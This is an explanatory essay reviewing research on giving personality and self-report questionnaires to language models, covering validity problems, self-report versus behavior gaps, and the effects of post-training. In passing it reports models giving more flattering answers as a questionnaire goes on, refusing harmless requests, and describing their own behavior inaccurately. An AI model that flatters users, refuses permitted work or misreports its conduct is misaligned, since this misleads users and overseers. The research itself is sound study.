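Psychologists often measure personality by asking people how far they agree with statements such as "I am talkative". Researchers now give language models the same questionnaires, or new ones written for models. Unlike a confidence report, a model's answer to such a statement usually can't be checked against an answer key, so researchers tend to support its validity by showing that it agrees with the model's other answers.

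A model's answers can be consistent with one another even if it has no self-knowledge. It may react to the wording of the statements or the order of the options, tend to agree with whatever it reads, or choose answers that make it look good. In its training text, people who call themselves talkative also usually say that they like parties. A model that reproduces this pattern will give consistent answers whether or not they are true of it.

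*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) cites earlier evidence of several of these problems. In one study, models tended to agree with both statements and their opposites, which shifted scores by up to 1.5 points. In another, models gave more flattering answers as a questionnaire went on, by up to 1.2 standard deviations, and the effect was larger in more capable models.

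### Consistent answers from models that have never shopped

In *AI Psychometrics*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked whether stronger models give more valid answers. They used 13 questions about how useful and easy to use Amazon's product recommendations are, and whether the respondent intends to keep shopping there. They compared GPT-4o with GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-3 with LLaMA-2, all long out of date, and gave the same questions to 248 people.

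The table shows averages over the three scales. Cronbach's alpha is a common measure of how well the items in a scale agree, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | LLaMA-2 | LLaMA-3 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cronbach's alpha | .90 | .93 | .62 | .85 | .84 |
| Correlation between different scales | .33 | .56 | .42 | .59 | .59 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the stronger models gave more valid answers. The convergent evidence in the first row supports this. But the correlations between different scales rose too, which weakens the discriminant evidence. Correcting for unreliability removes the rise for LLaMA, but for GPT the correlation still rises from about .36 to .60.

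The procedure also encouraged consistency. Each of the 500 runs per model began with a random answer to a random question, and the model then answered the rest with all the earlier answers in context. A model that is good at continuing a pattern will produce a high alpha. None of these models has bought anything, so their consistency can't reflect knowledge of their own shopping.

### A questionnaire about chatbot behavior

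Contreras wrote 60 short scenarios, each with four possible replies, and 240 statements about behaviors that vary among chatbots, such as flattering users, refusing harmless requests and adding disclaimers. In March 2026, 25 models from 17 developers, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, answered each item 30 times, each time in a new conversation.

Contreras then looked for groups of statements whose scores rose and fell together across models. This produced five scales with 100 statements in all: Responsiveness, Deference, Guardedness, Boldness and Verbosity. The scales were very internally consistent, with alphas of at least .93, and models' scores from the first 15 runs correlated at .965 or higher with those from the last 15.

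The models also took the Big Five Inventory, a standard questionnaire about five human personality traits. Contreras calls the table of correlations between the two sets of scales a multitrait-multimethod matrix, but it covers many traits with only one method, because models rate themselves on the same five-point scale in both questionnaires.

The largest of the 25 correlations was .53, between Boldness and Extraversion. The next largest were −.47 between Responsiveness and Extraversion, .45 between Boldness and Neuroticism, and −.42 between Deference and Agreeableness. Contreras had expected Boldness to correlate with Openness, but that correlation was not among the largest.

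No correlation was significant after correction for 25 comparisons, and Contreras concludes that the new scales measure something distinct from the Big Five. With only 25 models, though, a correlation had to reach about .59 to be significant. The 95% confidence interval around the correlation of .53 runs from about .17 to .77, so the overlap could be considerable.

A habit of agreeing may explain some of these correlations. Contreras worded about half of the statements in reverse to cancel out such a habit, but the published scoring key shows that item selection undid this. A model scores high on Boldness by agreeing with all ten Boldness statements, and high on Responsiveness by disagreeing with all 29 Responsiveness statements. For Extraversion, Contreras used only the statements that describe an extravert, because the full scale was unreliable. A model that tends to agree would therefore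 score high on Boldness and Extraversion and low on Responsiveness, which fits the two largest correlations.

The same habit seems to have shaped the scales. Agreeing that one gives more background than the user asked for counts toward Verbosity, but disagreeing that one gives the shortest adequate answer counts toward Responsiveness. If the models had answered purely by content, both statements should have ended up on the same scale.

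The scenarios test convergence better because a model picks a reply instead of rating itself. Scores from scenarios and from statements on the same topic correlated at −.07 on average.

### Self-description and behavior

To see how the models actually behave, Contreras collected 2,500 replies to 20 everyday requests, such as advice on boiling an expensive steak. A group of 151 people rated 300 of the replies on five statements, one for each scale. Three AI judges each rated all the replies except those by models from the judge's own developer.

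| Scale | How a model gets a high score | Self-report and people's ratings | Self-report and AI judges | People and AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Disagreeing with 29 statements | .18 | .53 | .59 |
| Deference | Disagreeing with 26 statements | −.10 | .14 | .25 |
| Guardedness | Agreeing with 16 statements | −.14 | −.11 | .63 |
| Boldness | Agreeing with 10 statements | .10 | −.11 | .55 |
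| Verbosity | Agreeing with 19 statements | .40 | .20 | .53 |

People and AI judges agreed fairly well in their ratings of the models, so the models differed in ways that observers could see. But the models' self-descriptions barely matched people's ratings, with an average correlation of .09. Self-reported Verbosity barely predicted even the number of words a model wrote (.12).

On Responsiveness, self-descriptions agreed more with the AI judges than with people. The difference is barely significant (p = .04, uncorrected for testing several scales). If it is real, a researcher who relied on AI judges alone would have thought the scale worked well.

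The questionnaire measures personality rather than self-awareness, and a model could be wordy without being aware of it. But the answers are claims about the model's own behavior, and a model aware of how it behaves should tend to get them right. Identical generic answers from every model couldn't track the differences in their behavior.

Contreras argues that the gap must lie in the models' self-reports, because the scales come from chatbot behavior and not from human psychology. The questionnaire may also contribute to the gap. Raters judged whether a reply deferred to the user, while models scored high on Deference by denying, among other things, that they often express enthusiasm or match a reply's length to the question. A fairer test would ask each model to rate its usual replies on the same five statements the raters used.

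Twenty-five models are too few to support firm conclusions about any single scale. The confidence interval for the Verbosity correlation runs from −.18 to .70, and Contreras estimates that confirming a true correlation of .40 would take about 50 models. The Verbosity result also depends heavily on GPT-5.4 Nano, which described itself as far less wordy than the other models described themselves (3.7 standard deviations below average) and which people rated the least wordy. The standardized scores in the paper's appendix give a correlation of .35, slightly below the reported .40, and it falls to .11 without Nano.

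The average over the five scales is more informative, because the upper limit of its confidence interval is .18. Because the human ratings are noisy, even perfect self-descriptions would correlate with them at only about .65 on average, so .18 corresponds to a true correlation of a little under .3. The real uncertainty is larger, since some of the models come from the same developer, but it is still fairly safe to say that these models did not describe themselves accurately on this questionnaire.

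### The two-process account

In *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026) propose that post-training, the stage that turns a base model into a chat assistant, explains why the models' answers were so stable if they weren't reporting how they behave. In their account, persona installation teaches a model to describe itself as warm, absorbed and full of purpose. Attribution gating teaches it not to claim distress, loss of control or dangerous ambitions, although it can still attribute them to people.

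The theory grew out of an earlier study in which 50 models answered 45 questionnaires written for humans. The answers differed mainly in how far a model presented itself as having experiences. Plisiecki and colleagues split this dimension into two scales of 24 statements each. Scale A covers distress and the other claims that gating suppresses, and scale B covers claims of a warm inner life.

Forty-one of the original models answered three versions of the questionnaire: the original statements, paraphrases, and new statements on the same themes. Scores on the same scale correlated at .84 across versions, compared with .27 for different scales. This design follows Campbell and Fiske more closely than Contreras's table does, because it measures each construct more than once. But all three versions use self-ratings, so the .84 is closer to a measure of reliability than of agreement between different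 methods.

The team then tested 206 openly available models, of which 183 gave enough usable answers. These included 67 pairs of a base model and its post-trained version. Post-training raised B in 62 of the 67 pairs, by an average of .20 on a scale from 0 to 1, and average B rose in all 11 organizations. A hardly changed on average (+.04), but it rose a lot at some companies and fell a lot at others. Larger post-trained models scored lower on A (a correlation of −.42), while among base models the correlation between size and A was weak (.11). The researchers had not predicted this pattern and say it needs confirmation.

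Base models could answer the questionnaire only with numbers on the response scale, whereas post-trained models answered freely and could refuse. This difference might account for some of the rise in B. Restricting a few post-trained models to numbers would show how much. The link with size appears among post-trained models alone, so the difference doesn't affect it.

A tendency to agree with statements was a problem here too, correlating at about .6 with the raw scores. Plisiecki and colleagues measured it with two pairs of opposite statements, such as one about being nervous and one about being calm. When they controlled for it, the correlation between A and B fell from .36 to .03. This is good evidence that the two scales are distinct, though four statements measure the tendency only roughly.

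The researchers also asked each model to answer as a typical person would. Among the first 41 models, the quarter with the lowest A scores endorsed distress at an average of .19 for themselves and .47 for the simulated person. The averages for the highest quarter were nearly the same, at .54 and .58. The low scorers could evidently understand the statements and agree with them, but did not agree when answering for themselves.

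A related result is less informative. The gap between a model's two sets of answers correlated with A at between −.84 and −.94. Plisiecki and colleagues note that this is partly mechanical, because the gap is the simulated person's score minus A itself. It could be entirely so. The simulated scores varied only 40% as much as the models' own, so even if the two were unrelated, the expected correlation would be

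$$-\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+0.4^2}}\approx-.93$$

According to the two-process account, training a model on what to say about itself would be enough to make its self-descriptions stable and consistent across rewordings, even without self-knowledge. The study did not compare the answers with behavior, and its claims concern only how models present themselves.

### Prompts that induce self-reference

A model's self-description can also change within a conversation. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) prompted seven models to focus on focus itself and keep feeding their output back into their input. They then asked what, if anything, "the direct subjective experience" was at that moment. An AI judge decided whether each reply reported an experience.

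| Prompt before the question | Replies reporting an experience, six models | Claude 4 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Focus on focus itself | 66–100% | 100% |
| Write a history of the Roman Empire, building on earlier output | 0% | 82% |
| Generate ideas about consciousness | 0–2% | 22% |
| None | 0% | 100% |

In another experiment, the models worked through 50 paradoxes after the same prompts and reflected on whether each one caused any inner conflict. An AI judge rated the replies for self-awareness from 1 to 5. Ratings were highest after the self-referential prompt. The reported statistics imply an advantage of about .9 standard deviations of the paired differences over the history prompt and .75 over the consciousness prompt, but only .3 over no prompt. Much of the contrast with the history and consciousness prompts therefore arose because those prompts lowered the ratings. A model that has just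 written about Rome may keep writing in the style of a textbook.

The controls show that neither asking a model to build on its own output, as the history prompt also does, nor raising the topic of consciousness is enough to produce the effect. But only the self-referential prompt tells the model to stay with the present state and avoid "abstract, third-person explanations". The usual denial, that an AI language model has no experiences, is close to such an explanation. A model that follows the instruction will tend to leave out the denial and describe the present moment directly, which the judge may count as an experience. A closer control would keep every other instruction but have the model focus on something else, such as a candle flame.

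The controls don't rule out fluent style as an explanation either. Many replies resemble writing about meditation, and the judge saw only the text. Human raters would be a useful check, because AI judges and people may have differed in Contreras's study. Berg and colleagues also found that models from different companies chose similar adjectives to describe their state after the self-referential prompt. However, several of these adjectives, including "focused", "present", "disciplined" and "self-referential", repeat or adapt words in the prompt.

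Within each model family, larger and newer models had higher self-awareness ratings. The researchers suggest that newer models enter the self-referential state more readily. But newer models are also better at writing and at following odd instructions, and the study measured neither skill. The first experiment provides little evidence about the trend, because five of the seven models reported an experience every time.

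Berg and colleagues' main argument against role-play rests on an experiment with Llama 3.3 70B. The model produced claims of being conscious in 96% of trials when they weakened internal features associated with deception and role-play, and in 16% when they strengthened them. If the claims were role-play, weakening the features should have made them less common. The result is evidence against deliberate role-play, but the researchers accept that a model could imitate human descriptions of experience without representing this as role-play. The model could also have been following the prompt, which need not involve those features.

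### Selfhood as consistency

In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (first posted in July 2025), Lin (2026) sets out the evidence researchers should collect before attributing psychological traits to models. Lin asks for several items per trait, scores that stay stable across repeated runs and different wordings, and correlations with related measures but not with unrelated ones. Before comparing the average scores of models and people, researchers must also show that the test works the same way in both. Lin treats results from fewer than five independent models as essentially descriptive, which would apply to the four models in the shopping study.

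Lin also proposes that, by default, researchers name a construct after the behavior they measured. They should use a human trait's name only if they have evidence that the test measures the same thing in models. In Lin's worked example, "LLM selfhood" is renamed "self-referential response consistency".

This makes the construct much easier to measure, because a researcher can ask a model about itself in several ways, over many runs, and see how well the answers agree without having to decide whether the model has a self. The plainer name also makes it harder to mistake a high score for self-awareness.

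The new definition does not require a model's answers to be true. GLM, which called itself Claude half the time, would become perfectly consistent if it always did. Agreement between answers to repeated or reworded questions is mostly reliability, and Contreras's models were highly reliable but described their behavior poorly. Lin warns that very high consistency can be suspicious, because a model may be keeping up a coherent story instead of answering each question separately.

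The workflow requires researchers to check whether scores predict behavior. For self-referential consistency, the natural prediction is that models with more consistent answers also describe themselves more accurately. To test this, researchers would need questions about behavior they can observe and enough models that differ in consistency.
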